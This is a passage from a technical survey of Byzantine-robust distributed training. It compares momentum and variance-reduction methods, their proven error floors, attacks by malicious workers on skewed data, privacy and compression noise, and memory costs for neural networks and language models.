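With σ² = 100, ℓ = 1 and D = 5, the bound is 4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. Dahan and Levy say that ordinary momentum reduces the variance by a factor of about √T, which leaves about 1 after 10,000 rounds.

The guarantee covers only convex losses on a bounded region, so it does not apply to neural networks. It also weakens as the region grows, because the bound contains D².

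Dahan and Levy also propose an alternative to nearest-neighbour mixing that needs less computation. The server runs any robust aggregator, then averages the (1 − δ)n messages closest to its output. It compares each message with only one point, whereas mixing compares every pair of messages.

### Averaging the gradients twice

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* uses the term double momentum for something else. In its method Byz-DM21, each worker keeps an ordinary momentum average v of its gradients and then averages v again:

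$$u \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,u + \eta\, v .$$

The workers send u, in compressed form. Byz-VR-DM21 is the same except that v is a STORM estimate. Neither method requires convexity.

The case for a second average rests on a calculation with one parameter. If each gradient has independent noise of variance σ², the noise variances eventually become

$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,\sigma^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(u)=\frac{\eta\,(2-2\eta+\eta^2)}{(2-\eta)^3}\,\sigma^2 ,$$

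where v is the ordinary momentum average. Their ratio approaches one half as η gets small. This is correct, but the second average also doubles the lag, and a single average with a smaller η has almost the same effect.

| Method | Noise variance, as a share of σ² | Mean age of the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One average, η = 0.1 | 5.3% | 9 rounds |
| Two averages, η = 0.1 | 2.6% | 18 rounds |
| One average, η = 1/19 | 2.7% | 18 rounds |

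The stated convergence rates are of order 1/ε⁴ for Byz-DM21 and 1/ε³ for Byz-VR-DM21, down to an error floor proportional to κζ², where κ is the aggregator constant from *Fixing by Mixing*. Both bounds multiply the noise by a power of κ + 1, where Karimireddy and colleagues' bound has cδ + 1/n instead. Even without attackers, when κ can be zero, this factor is still 1, so adding workers barely lowers the bounds.

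The faster rate also has a problem. STORM removes the lag from v, but the second average puts a lag back into u, and the theorem allows steps of order √η, which are too long for that lag. For example, on the loss ½x² with no noise, attackers or compression, v is always the exact gradient. If x starts at 1, with η = 0.0001 and the largest step size the theorem allows, 0.0005, the model reaches the minimum after about 2,000 rounds. By then u still consists mostly of old gradients, and it carries the model on to about −1.5, farther from the minimum than where it started. Over a long run the squared gradients add up to about 21,000, while the theorem limits the sum to 1,000.

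The theorem therefore can't hold as stated for small η. Steps of order η, which the theorem for Byz-DM21 requires, would limit the lag but bring the rate back to 1/ε⁴. A larger, fixed weight in the second average would probably allow 1/ε³. The experiments used η = 0.1, where the extra lag is only nine rounds, so this problem doesn't cast doubt on them.

### Image classification with eight attackers among twenty workers

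In the main experiments, the researchers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 64, and a small convolutional network on FEMNIST with batches of 32. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and the experiments used a random 5% of its 805,263 images. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds and had 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median or a trimmed mean. The researchers chose the step size from 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 and repeated each run with three random seeds.

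They compared their two methods with Byz-VR-MARINA, BR-DIANA and Byz-EF21-SGDM. Workers in BR-DIANA use plain stochastic gradients, while Byz-EF21-SGDM uses one ordinary momentum average. All five methods compressed each message to a tenth of its entries. The next table gives the highest test accuracies during training on CIFAR-10 with the geometric median.

| Method | Shift hidden in noise | Inner-product manipulation | Flipped labels | Reversed signs | No attack |
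|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-DIANA | 65.86% | 61.03% | 51.96% | 51.62% | 67.64% |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 50.76% | 42.86% | 69.03% | 69.63% | 71.07% |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 64.14% | 64.90% | 72.75% | 80.12% | 80.94% |
| Byz-DM21 | 63.47% | 64.26% | 65.98% | 78.42% | 80.10% |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 68.63% | 66.20% | 73.34% | 81.19% | 82.33% |

Byz-VR-DM21 did best in every column. The STORM correction added between two and seven points to Byz-DM21's accuracy. The second average cannot explain the lead, because Byz-DM21, which has the second average but not the correction, did slightly worse than single momentum in four columns and nearly seven points worse under flipped labels.

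The result was the opposite on FEMNIST. Byz-DM21 beat single momentum under every attack, by 6.5 points against the hidden shift (79.45% versus 72.94%) and by 1.3 points against reversed signs. Adding the correction changed accuracy by about one point at most.

In a third experiment, the researchers gave the workers very different parts of CIFAR-10. The lowest accuracy over the four attacks, again with the geometric median, was as follows.

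| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, very different data | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR-DIANA | 51.62% | 48.00% | 61.06% |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 42.86% | 26.76% | 51.45% |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | 64.14% | 20.23% | 72.94% |
| Byz-DM21 | 63.47% | 55.64% | 79.01% |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 66.20% | 59.36% | 79.40% |

With very different data, accuracy under the hidden shift attack fell to 20% with single momentum and stayed at 56% with two averages, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. But all three momentum methods used η = 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single, longer average would have done as well. Plain stochastic gradients reached 60.52% against the same attack, more than any momentum method, so noise alone does not explain the ranking.

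The design gives Byz-VR-DM21 an advantage because that method computes two gradients per example, so it did twice the work of Byz-DM21 and single momentum over 5,000 rounds. The comparison with Byz-VR-MARINA is also uneven, because Byz-VR-MARINA sent randomly chosen entries of each message while the momentum methods sent the largest ones. No run used STORM with a single average, which would have tested BR-MVR and separated the effects of the two changes.

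In an additional CIFAR-10 comparison, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which occasionally computes full gradients, came close to Byz-VR-DM21 in accuracy and sometimes did slightly better than Byz-DM21. The streaming method therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy for workers with small, fixed datasets.

### What "batch-free" means

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* calls its two methods batch-free, meaning that they never compute a full gradient and that their theorems set no minimum batch size, unlike the second theorem for BR-LSVRG. A worker can use just one new example per round, as each worker did in the paper's logistic regression experiments on a9a and w8a.

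Larger batches still reduce the number of rounds for methods described by this term, as in the BR-MVR example, and the term also allows a large first batch. Byz-VR-DM21 starts from an ordinary stochastic gradient, and with a small η the noise in that first estimate takes about 1/η rounds to fade. At a batch size of 1, the initial-noise term in its theorem shrinks only as T^(−1/3), too slowly for the 1/ε³ rate. A first batch of order T^(1/3), about 100 examples in a run of a million rounds, would make the initial-noise term small enough.

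## Noise and disagreement that remain

A worker that computes its full local gradient in every round has no sampling noise. Honest workers' messages can still differ because the workers hold different data, add random noise to protect privacy, or compress their messages to save bandwidth. Attackers can also use these differences to disguise harmful messages.

### Exact gradients that disagree

Suppose ten workers send exact gradients for a model with one parameter, x. Eight of them send x and the other two send x − 5. If all ten are honest, the average gradient is x − 1 and the loss is lowest at x = 1. If the two are attackers with invented data, the honest gradient is x and the loss is lowest at x = 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it ends up with the same model. Whatever model that is, the squared gradient is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

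In general, let a fraction δ of the workers send x − a and the rest send x. If everyone is honest, ζ² is δ(1 − δ)a². The two possible minimisers lie δa apart, so in one of the cases the squared gradient is at least

$$\frac{\delta^2a^2}{4} = \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)} .$$

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a limit of this order, Ω(δζ²), for all algorithms. Momentum and gradient differences can avoid the earlier lower bound for noisy messages, which applied to a single round. They don't help against this limit, because the attackers follow the protocol on false data, so their history can't be distinguished from an honest worker's.

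With exact gradients and a step size of 1/L, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that training reaches a squared gradient norm of at most

$$4\kappa\zeta^2 + \frac{4LF_0}{T} .$$

No aggregator can have a κ below δ/(1 − 2δ), where δ is the fraction of attackers. For Krum and the two medians, the proven κ does not go to zero as δ does, so neither does the error floor that follows from it. Nearest-neighbour mixing lowers κ to order δ, which matches the lower bound up to constants.

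The floor can disappear if the honest workers agree at the solution. Rammal and colleagues allow for this by replacing the constant limit ζ² on heterogeneity with ζ² plus B times the squared length of the average gradient, so workers may disagree more where that gradient is large.

If ζ = 0, the workers' gradients may differ during training, but wherever the average gradient is zero, every worker's gradient is zero too. This typically happens when a model has enough parameters to fit all the workers' data at once. Byz-DASHA-PAGE then converges without an error floor if δ is below 1/((8c + 4√c)B). With c = B = 1, the limit is just over 8% of workers being attackers.

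### More local data instead of more sampling

Workers disagree even if all their examples come from the same distribution. If a worker draws m examples independently, its full local gradient averages m independent single-example gradients. At any fixed x, the expected squared distance between this local gradient and the gradient over the whole distribution is therefore σ²/m. With many honest workers, ζ² is also about σ²/m.

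A message based on b examples, drawn with replacement from m local examples, has an expected squared distance of roughly σ²/b + σ²/m from the gradient over the whole distribution. With σ² = 100 and m = 1,000, this distance is 1.1 at b = 100 and 0.2 at b = 1,000. Variance reduction shrinks only the first term, so it can lower the distance to 0.1 but no further. Lowering it to 0.01 takes 10,000 local examples.

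This remainder matters for a model's performance on new data. With 40 honest workers, the average over all 40,000 honest examples has an expected squared error of 0.0025. If 10 attackers join, δ is 0.2 and an aggregation error of δζ² is 0.02, which is eight times as large.

Collecting more examples on each phone doesn't reduce the part of ζ² that comes from lasting differences between people.

### Comparing the error floors

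Momentum with a robust aggregator has a floor of order cδζ², according to Gorbunov and colleagues. The floor they prove for Byz-VR-MARINA without compression is of order (m/b)cδζ², which is about 31 times as large for m = 1,000 and b = 32. (Byrd-SAGA's floor, which bounds a squared distance instead, stays above zero even as δ approaches zero.)

The table below includes the constants for 20 workers with δ = 0.2 and c = 1. The last column uses the conversion κ = 2cδ, which follows from *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*.

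| Method | Proven floor for the squared gradient norm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 4κζ² | 1.6ζ² |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | (8cδ + √(8cδ/((1 − δ)n)))ζ² | 1.9ζ² |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | 32κζ² | 12.8ζ² |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 24cδζ²·m/b | 150ζ² |

Byz-DASHA-PAGE and Byz-VR-DM21 avoid the factor m/b because each worker builds on its own past estimate, so aggregation errors don't carry over into later messages.

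When workers hold separate samples from the same distribution, substituting ζ² = σ²/m into Byz-VR-MARINA's floor gives 24cδσ²/b. The dataset size cancels, leaving a floor of the same order as the aggregation error with plain stochastic gradients. In this setting, the theorem shows no benefit from variance reduction against attackers.

However, the factor comes from the proof and not from the method. Let e_t be the error in the server's estimate ĝ_t. When the coin lands heads, honest workers send full gradients, so the new squared error is at most 4cδζ², however large the old one was. On tails, the estimate keeps its old error, and the new errors are proportional to the model's movement. Treating heads and tails separately gives

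$$\mathbb{E}\|e_{t+1}\|^2 \le 4p\,c\delta\zeta^2+\Big(1-\frac p2\Big)\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2+(\text{terms proportional to } \|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2).$$

The contribution of heterogeneity settles at 4pcδζ² / (p/2) = 8cδζ². The existing limit on the step size still controls the movement terms, so the theorem holds with a floor of 8cδζ². For the example in the table, the floor is 1.6ζ² instead of 150ζ².

Rammal and colleagues found that Byz-VR-MARINA ended with a larger error than their own methods when workers held different data. Their experiments used compression, and errors that build up between full gradient computations may explain the difference.

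### Attacks on skewed data

Attackers can exploit disagreement among honest workers even without gradient noise. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST with five of 25 workers copying one honest worker, and divided the data among workers either randomly or by class. Dividing it by class lowered accuracy from 90.36% to 37.33% with Krum and from 92.92% to 78.93% with the geometric median, but only from 93.16% to 91.53% with centered clipping.

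Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, describe a stronger attack called STRIKE. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 honest workers and found that many of the gradients formed a dense group away from the average. Robust aggregators tend to give more weight to dense groups, so STRIKE places the false gradients within the spread of such a group. The server then gives more weight to that group and less to honest workers with unusual data.

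The next table compares STRIKE with the most damaging of six older attacks. Multi-Krum averages several messages with low Krum scores. DnC is a 2021 defence that had withstood the older attacks better than most other defences.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, older attacks | CIFAR-10, STRIKE | FEMNIST, older attacks | FEMNIST, STRIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.55% | 42.90% | 62.06% | 22.13% |
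| Coordinate-wise median | 49.20% | 48.29% | 58.38% | 55.19% |
| Geometric median | 53.61% | 52.92% | 66.19% | 39.43% |
| Centered clipping | 51.00% | 50.67% | 72.12% | 18.88% |
| DnC | 60.81% | 59.16% | 75.40% | 17.56% |

The largest difference is 57.84 percentage points, for DnC on FEMNIST with 20% attackers. On CIFAR-10, most differences are too small to show that STRIKE is stronger. Liu and colleagues suggest that the honest gradients are more skewed on FEMNIST.

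Nearest-neighbour mixing did not stop the STRIKE attack. On a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, adding mixing lowered accuracy under STRIKE from 43.30% to 40.38% with the geometric median and from 53.40% to 38.91% with DnC. STRIKE's messages lie close to many honest ones, so mixing does not isolate them.

The workers in these experiments trained for several passes over their own data before sending an update, so STRIKE probably relied little on sampling noise. Liu and colleagues did not test the variance-reduced methods described here. They expect measures that reduce heterogeneity to weaken STRIKE, although it remained competitive with the older attacks on identically distributed data.

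### Noise added for privacy

Gradients can reveal information about the examples used to compute them. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single example from a worker's messages. Workers usually achieve it by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length M and adding Gaussian noise to the average before sending it.

Replacing one example changes an average over b gradients by at most 2M/b, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size. For a common level of protection in one round (privacy parameters of 1 and 10⁻⁵), the standard formula gives a standard deviation of about 9.7M/b in each parameter. Over d parameters, the total variance is

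$$\frac{94\,d\,M^2}{b^2} .$$

This noise affects an aggregator like any other variance. Its variance falls faster than sampling variance as batches grow, but increases with model size. The average gradient can't be longer than M, and just keeping the noise variance below M² requires batches of more than 970 examples for a model with 10,000 parameters and more than 9,700 for one with a million. The required batch size grows as the gradient shrinks during training.

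Guarantees like Krum's require the noise to be small compared with the gradient. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* concludes that many such guarantees no longer hold once honest workers add privacy noise, though careful retuning can still give reasonable accuracy.

Momentum can average out the noise that workers add for privacy, but every additional round reveals more about the same examples. To keep the same overall protection for T rounds, a worker has to increase the noise variance per round roughly in proportion to T. Averaging over all T rounds divides the variance by about T, which only cancels this increase. Randomly sampling examples lowers the amount of noise needed but doesn't change how it grows with T. If the worker keeps the noise per round fixed, a longer average is more accurate, but the overall privacy guarantee is weaker.

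SAGA and SVRG corrections do not remove privacy noise, because the worker adds fresh noise after making the correction. Gradient differences should need less noise, since they are small when the model has changed little. But in a recursive estimate the noise accumulates until the next full gradient, which also needs privacy noise.

### Noise from compression

Large models require large messages, so workers often compress what they send. One method keeps k of a message's d entries, chosen at random, multiplies them by d/k and sets the rest to zero. The result equals the original message on average, and its expected squared error is ω times the squared norm of the original, with ω = d/k − 1.

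Suppose a gradient consists of ten ones, and each worker sends one randomly chosen entry multiplied by ten. The message then contains one 10 and nine zeros, and its squared distance from the gradient is 9² + 9 = 90. Two honest workers with identical gradients will usually send very different messages.

Compression noise largely averages out when there are no attackers, but when there are, the aggregator's bias makes it as harmful as sampling noise. *BROADCAST*, by Heng Zhu and Qing Ling, proves the following floors for the squared distance to the solution when the aggregator is the geometric median. C is the constant from the geometric-median bound, and M² now bounds the mean squared length of single-example gradients.

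| Workers compress | Error floor |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradients | (4C²/μ²)(σ² + ζ² + ωM²) |
| SAGA messages | (10C²/μ²)(ζ² + ωM²) |
| SAGA messages, by the BROADCAST method | about (8.2C²/μ²)(1 + 6ω)ζ² |

Gorbunov and colleagues object that the first two results assume bounded gradients, which contradicts strong convexity. The BROADCAST method needs no such bound. Its workers use SAGA to reduce sampling noise and compress only the part of each message that the server can't already predict. For each worker i, the worker and the server keep identical copies of a vector hᵢ. In every round,

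1. the worker computes its SAGA message vᵢ,
2. it compresses vᵢ − hᵢ and sends the result,
3. the server adds hᵢ to the result to reconstruct the message, and
4. both add a small multiple of the compressed difference to hᵢ.

As training converges, vᵢ stabilizes and hᵢ approaches it, so the difference to be compressed shrinks. If hᵢ is 0.9 in every entry of the example above, the difference is 0.1 in every entry and the expected squared error falls from 90 to 0.9.

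The theorem has a restrictive assumption:

$$\omega\,C^2 \le \frac{\mu^2}{56\,L^2} .$$

With L/μ = 10 and δ = 0.2, the theorem requires ω to be at most 0.000025. A worker may then leave out at most one entry in 40,000, which is hardly any compression.

Zhu and Ling trained logistic regression with 50 honest workers and 20 attackers. Honest workers sent 10% of the entries, so ω was 9, at least 5,600 times the theorem's limit even if L equals μ. Under sign flipping and the zero-gradient attack, compressing SAGA messages directly left large errors, while BROADCAST did slightly better than SAGA without compression. The attackers also had to compress their messages, which may explain the small advantage. These results suggest that BROADCAST works under much weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

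Byz-VR-MARINA compresses gradient differences, so its compression noise shrinks as the model's updates get smaller. Its theorem allows any ω if the steps are small enough, but workers must still occasionally send uncompressed full gradients. Byz-DASHA-PAGE avoids this by slightly correcting each difference for earlier compression errors before compressing it.

Compression slows training even when it leaves no error floor. Ignoring constants, the factor in Byz-DASHA-PAGE's bound rises from 1.7 without compression to 8.0 at ω = 9 for 20 workers with m = 1,000, b = 32, c = 1 and δ = 0.2. By this bound, training takes nearly five times as many rounds, but each message contains a tenth as many entries, so the workers send just under half as many entries in total.

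## Computation, memory and use with neural networks

To reduce noise, an honest worker must compute extra gradients, use extra memory or occasionally pass over all its data. The next table compares these requirements, where d is the number of model parameters. The counts of stored numbers exclude the current parameters and the gradient that the worker is computing. The last column converts these counts to memory for ResNet-20 (about 0.27 million parameters), with 6,250 images per worker and four bytes per number.

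| Method | Gradients per round | Numbers stored | Full passes over local data | Memory for ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | b | 0 | None | 0 |
| Momentum | b | d | None | 1.1 MB |
| SAGA | b | (m + 1)d | One at the start | 6.8 GB |
| Loopless SVRG | 3b on average | 2d | Every m/b rounds on average, each worker at its own time | 2.2 MB |
| SARAH and PAGE | Just under 3b on average | d | Every m/b rounds on average, all workers together | 1.1 MB |
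| STORM | 2b | 2d | None | 2.2 MB |

The row for larger batches needs a larger b than the other rows, so its smaller entry doesn't mean it takes the least computation. SVRG stores the reference point and the full gradient there, and STORM stores the last estimate and the previous parameters. The table's entries for SARAH and PAGE are for Byz-VR-MARINA, where the server sends its estimate ĝ to every worker and each worker stores only the previous parameters.

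Combined methods need more memory. In Byz-VR-DM21, from *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, each worker keeps four vectors: two averages, the previous parameters and a copy of the vector the server stores for that worker. The server stores one such vector per worker.

SVRG's total of 3b consists of 2b gradients for the drawn examples and, with p = b/m, an average of b for new reference points. With PAGE, the full gradient replaces the small batch instead of adding to it, so the expected total is

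$$pm + 2(1-p)\,b = 3b - \frac{2b^2}{m} .$$

For m = 1,000 and b = 32, the totals are 96 and 94. Halving p would lower SVRG's total only to 2.5b and would double the average age of the reference point.

These averages leave out the time SVRG workers spend waiting for each other when each flips its own coin to decide whether to start a full pass. With 50 honest workers, m = 1,000 and b = 32, at least one worker starts a full pass in 80% of rounds. If time is proportional to the number of gradients the slowest worker computes, an average round takes as long as computing 867 gradients, compared with 96 if the workers shared one coin.

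The extra computation is worthwhile mainly when the operator wants high accuracy. *Adaptive Variance Reduction across Smoothness and Noise Conditions* (2026) gives the total number of gradients for SVRG on non-convex losses as order m + m^(2/3)/ε², where m is the number of training examples and ε is the target gradient norm. Plain stochastic gradients need order 1/ε⁴. Without attackers, and ignoring constants, training on 50,000 examples to ε² = 0.01 takes about 186,000 gradients with SVRG and 10,000 with plain stochastic gradients. Training to ε² = 0.0001 takes about 14 million with SVRG and 100 million with plain stochastic gradients.

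### The size of SAGA's table

For a linear model such as logistic regression, the gradient on an example is the example's features multiplied by a single number. The worker already has the features, so it needs to store only that number, and the table for 1,000 examples takes 4 kilobytes. The worker can compute the gradient of a regulariser exactly and add it separately.

This shortcut does not work for neural networks. One gradient of ResNet-20 takes 1.08 MB, while the CIFAR-10 image it is computed from takes 3 kB. If eight workers share the 50,000 training images, each worker's table takes 6,250 × 1.08 MB, or about 6.8 GB. ResNet-50, a common network for larger photographs, has about 25.6 million parameters, so each gradient takes about 102 MB. For the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, the tables would take about 130 TB across all workers.

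A worker can shrink its table by splitting its data into fixed batches and storing one gradient per batch. With batches of 32, the table takes about 210 MB per worker for ResNet-20 and about 4 TB in total for ResNet-50. Fixed batches also suit standard software, but the same examples must always be in the same batch.

Defazio and Bottou (2018), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, call SAGA impractical for large models because of its storage requirements. They also note that a worker using SVRG could store the single-example gradients from its full pass instead of recomputing them. This would reduce the computation from 3b to 2b gradients per round but require a table as large as SAGA's.

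Even with unlimited memory, SAGA would not help the many language models that see each example only once.

### Gradient counts and running time

A graphics processor performs thousands of calculations at once, and a small batch leaves much of it idle. The processor also has to load the model's parameters from memory for each batch, whatever the batch's size. Extra examples therefore add little time until the processor is fully occupied. In the timings by Yang and colleagues, a round took about 65 milliseconds whether each worker drew 32 or 128 examples.

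Going from 32 to 128 examples quarters the sampling variance, and on that hardware it took almost no extra time. SVRG, SARAH and STORM all require a second gradient at older parameters, which is harder to compute without adding time. The worker has to run the examples through a different set of parameters, so it cannot add them to the same batch.

Even where extra gradients take no extra time, they still use electricity and drain phone batteries.

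### Workers that appear rarely

Most of these estimators are designed for workers that take part in nearly every round and store what they computed before, but phones often do neither. If a server with a million phones samples 1,000 of them in each of 5,000 rounds, an average phone takes part five times, about 1,000 rounds apart. With 200 local examples and batches of 20, it would need to take part ten times to go through its data once, so a SAGA table would stay out of date for the whole run. Momentum would average gradients from models that are thousands of rounds old.

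SVRG and STORM have the same problem, since their corrections rely on the current parameters being close to the ones the phone saved. Some systems also keep nothing on the phone between rounds, which rules out storing tables, reference points or momentum there. The server could store the vectors instead, but one vector per phone for ResNet-20 would take about 1.1 TB in total, and each phone would have to download its vector before using it.

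Larger batches need no memory of earlier rounds, and neither do the gradient differences in Byz-VR-MARINA if the server sends both the old and the new parameters. With partial participation, though, the server still occasionally needs a large sample of phones to compute full gradients.

Computing the exact local gradient every round may be practical on a phone because it holds few examples. A worker with at most 3b examples needs no more computation for this than SVRG uses on average. The phone above holds 200 examples, so exact gradients would take no more computation than SVRG with batches of 67.

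Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues say in *Bant* (2026) that few Byzantine-robust methods cover partial participation or workers that take several training steps between messages. They also say that researchers often study only variants of plain stochastic gradient descent and neglect Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

### Why SVRG failed on deep networks

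There is little evidence on variance reduction for neural networks under attack. SAGA protected a small network on MNIST against some attacks, and Byz-VR-DM21 performed best in the comparison on CIFAR-10, while Byz-VR-MARINA often did worse than momentum. Researchers have tested variance reduction on larger networks only without attackers, so the remaining results in this section all come from ordinary training. They are still relevant because a correction that fails to reduce noise in ordinary training leaves malicious gradients just as hard to distinguish from honest ones.

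Defazio and Bottou trained image-recognition networks with SVRG and took a new reference point once per epoch. They first had to deal with training techniques that break the finite-sum assumption.

Random augmentation changes an image each time the worker uses it, such as by cropping or mirroring it. If the worker crops an image differently for the current gradient and the reference gradient, the two no longer belong to the same example and their noise does not cancel. Defazio and Bottou solved this by recording the random change during the full pass and reusing it for the rest of the epoch. On LeNet, a small early network, the variance then started at zero in each epoch and stayed lower throughout than it did without the recording.

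Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch, so the loss on one image depends on which other images are in the batch. The software also keeps running averages of these statistics, and training diverged when it updated them at both the current and the reference parameters. Defazio and Bottou restored the running averages after computing each reference gradient. Dropout switches off random parts of the network. As with augmentation, the worker has to make the same random choices when computing both gradients.

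After solving these problems where they arose, Defazio and Bottou measured the variance of SVRG's gradients on CIFAR-10 and divided it by the variance of plain stochastic gradients. SVRG computes about three times as many gradients as plain SGD, so it is worthwhile only if this ratio is below 1/3. Plain SGD could reach a ratio of 1/3 with the same number of gradients by tripling its batch size.

LeNet, with about 62,000 parameters, had variance ratios between 1/4 and 1/2 early in training, so even on this small network SVRG was worthwhile for only part of each epoch. On ResNet-110 and a DenseNet, with 1.7 and 1.5 million parameters, SVRG increased the variance for most of each epoch, often nearly doubling it, until the step size was first reduced at epoch 150.

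A simple calculation explains that number. Suppose that the gradients at the current and the reference parameters vary equally from batch to batch, and let r be their correlation. The correction then multiplies the variance by

$$1 + 1 - 2r = 2(1-r) .$$

If the model has moved so far that the two gradients are unrelated, r is 0 and the ratio is 2. SVRG reduces the variance only if r is above 0.5, and it beats a batch three times as large only if r is above 0.83. Under attack, a ratio of 2 would double the bound on the squared aggregation error. A larger batch using the same number of gradients would cut that bound to a third, so the bound with SVRG would be six times the bound with the larger batch.

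Defazio and Bottou traced the failure to how fast the model's parameters move. Within an epoch, the parameters of the larger DenseNet moved away from the reference point much faster than LeNet's. The gradients changed by similar amounts per unit of distance in both networks, so the DenseNet's loss was not noticeably less smooth.

More frequent reference points would not have solved the problem. For the two larger networks, the variance was only down to half that of plain gradients 2% of the way into an epoch, and by 11% it was higher. Defazio and Bottou also tried a version that needs less computation because it calculates the reference gradient on a batch ten times the normal size instead of the whole dataset. Its variance was a tenth of the usual level at the first step and then rose quickly. They could not get SARAH-style methods to converge reliably, which they attribute to errors building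 up between full gradients.

SVRG trained LeNet slightly faster than plain stochastic gradients did, but it was slightly slower for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Switching to SVRG after 20, 40, 60 or 80 epochs did not improve the test accuracy of ResNet-50.

Molodtsov and colleagues cite Defazio and Bottou for the claim that variance-reduced methods are prone to overfitting, but Defazio and Bottou complained that the variance did not fall and did not report overfitting. They also warn that small MNIST networks are unrepresentative of harder problems, which applies equally to the experiment with SAGA under attack.

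Several researchers have since tried to adapt variance reduction to deep learning. In *Variance Reduction in Deep Learning*, Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse (2021) use several momentum averages to exploit clusters of similar examples, and report faster convergence on CIFAR and ImageNet. The theory is less developed. *Learning Theory of the SVRG* (2026) studies how well models trained with SVRG and SAGA perform on new data, but only for convex losses, and leaves neural networks to future work.

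### Weakening the correction

If the reference gradient is a poor guide to the current one, subtracting all of it adds noise. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, multiply SVRG's correction by a coefficient α. In the notation used for SVRG, the message becomes

$$v_i = \frac1b\sum_{j\in S_i}\nabla f_{i,j}(x) - \alpha\left(\frac1b\sum_{j\in S_i}\nabla f_{i,j}(w_i) - \nabla f_i(w_i)\right).$$

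The estimate remains unbiased for any α fixed in advance. On CIFAR-10, the best α stayed near 1 for logistic regression but dropped to about 0.6 for a two-layer network and 0.4 for a four-layer one. It also fell as training went on. With α = 1, SVRG reduced the four-layer network's gradient variance for only five epochs and then raised it well above that of plain gradients.

Finding the best α in every round takes as much computation as a full gradient, so Yin and colleagues start with a value between 0.5 and 1 and reduce it steadily to zero. They tested this on ImageNet with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. The table shows accuracy on images held back from training. The first four networks have 5 to 19 million parameters and the last two have 86 and 89 million.

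| Network | AdamW | With SVRG | With decreasing α |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-F | 76.0% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| ViT-T | 73.9% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
| Swin-F | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| Mixer-S | 76.4% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.6% | 78.0% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7% | 80.8% | 83.1% |

The coefficient removed most of the harm that SVRG did to the larger networks, but improved on AdamW alone by at most half a point. It lowered the training loss of all six networks, though by only 0.002 to 0.011 for the two largest. Gains were larger on some small datasets. On photographs of pets, accuracy was 72.8% with AdamW, 17.6% with SVRG and 77.8% with a decreasing α.

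All methods trained for the same number of epochs, so the corrected versions computed about three times as many gradients. To offset this, they must bring the variance ratio below 1/3. With the best α, the ratio is 1 − r², which is never above 1. Meeting the threshold still requires r above 0.82, compared with 0.83 for ordinary SVRG. At r = 0.4, three times the computation would lower the variance by only 16%.

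Yin and colleagues also found that their method beat AdamW only when batches were large enough. This is a drawback for a defence meant to make large batches unnecessary. Yin and colleagues suggest that small batches weaken the correlation between the two gradients. But averaging over fewer independent examples doesn't by itself change that correlation, so the cause remains unclear.

### MARS and language models

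Language models avoid some of these problems, because their developers now rarely use random augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, therefore tried variance reduction again with a weakened form of STORM. In the earlier notation for STORM, and leaving out a step that clips long gradients, their estimate is

$$v \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,v + \eta\, g(x_{\text{new}},\xi) + \alpha(1-\eta)\big(g(x_{\text{new}},\xi) - g(x_{\text{old}},\xi)\big).$$

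Setting α = 0 gives ordinary momentum and α = 1 gives STORM. The correction uses parameters from only one step earlier, so it is much less out of date than SVRG's.

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 125, 355 and 770 million parameters on web text. For the largest model, AdamW needed 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to reach a validation loss of 2.58, while MARS combined with AdamW needed 28 billion. The lowest losses were 2.511 for MARS and 2.568 for AdamW.

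These results are less relevant to attackers than they appear. To avoid computing a second gradient, Yuan and colleagues ran their main experiments with an approximation. They replaced g(x_old, ξ) with the gradient from the previous round, which came from different examples, so the noise in the two gradients no longer cancels. If the model barely moves and η = 0.1, ordinary momentum leaves 5.3% of the variance of a single gradient. The approximation leaves 7.1% at α = 0.1 and all of it at α = 1, where it reduces to a plain stochastic gradient.

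The approximation must therefore help in some other way, probably by correcting the lag of momentum. Yuan and colleagues showed that one choice of α reproduces the momentum in Adan, an optimiser based on Nesterov's acceleration. They also found that the exact version, which uses the second gradient, was only slightly better, which suggests that noise reduction contributed little to the gain. Correcting lag can still help against attackers if it lets workers average over more rounds, but nobody has tested this with MARS.

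The gain seems real. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), an independent comparison on models of up to 720 million parameters, lists the approximate form of MARS among the best optimisers and finds that it benefits from large batches. *MARS-M* (2025) combines MARS with Muon, an optimiser that treats parameters as matrices, and reports lower losses than Muon-based training alone.

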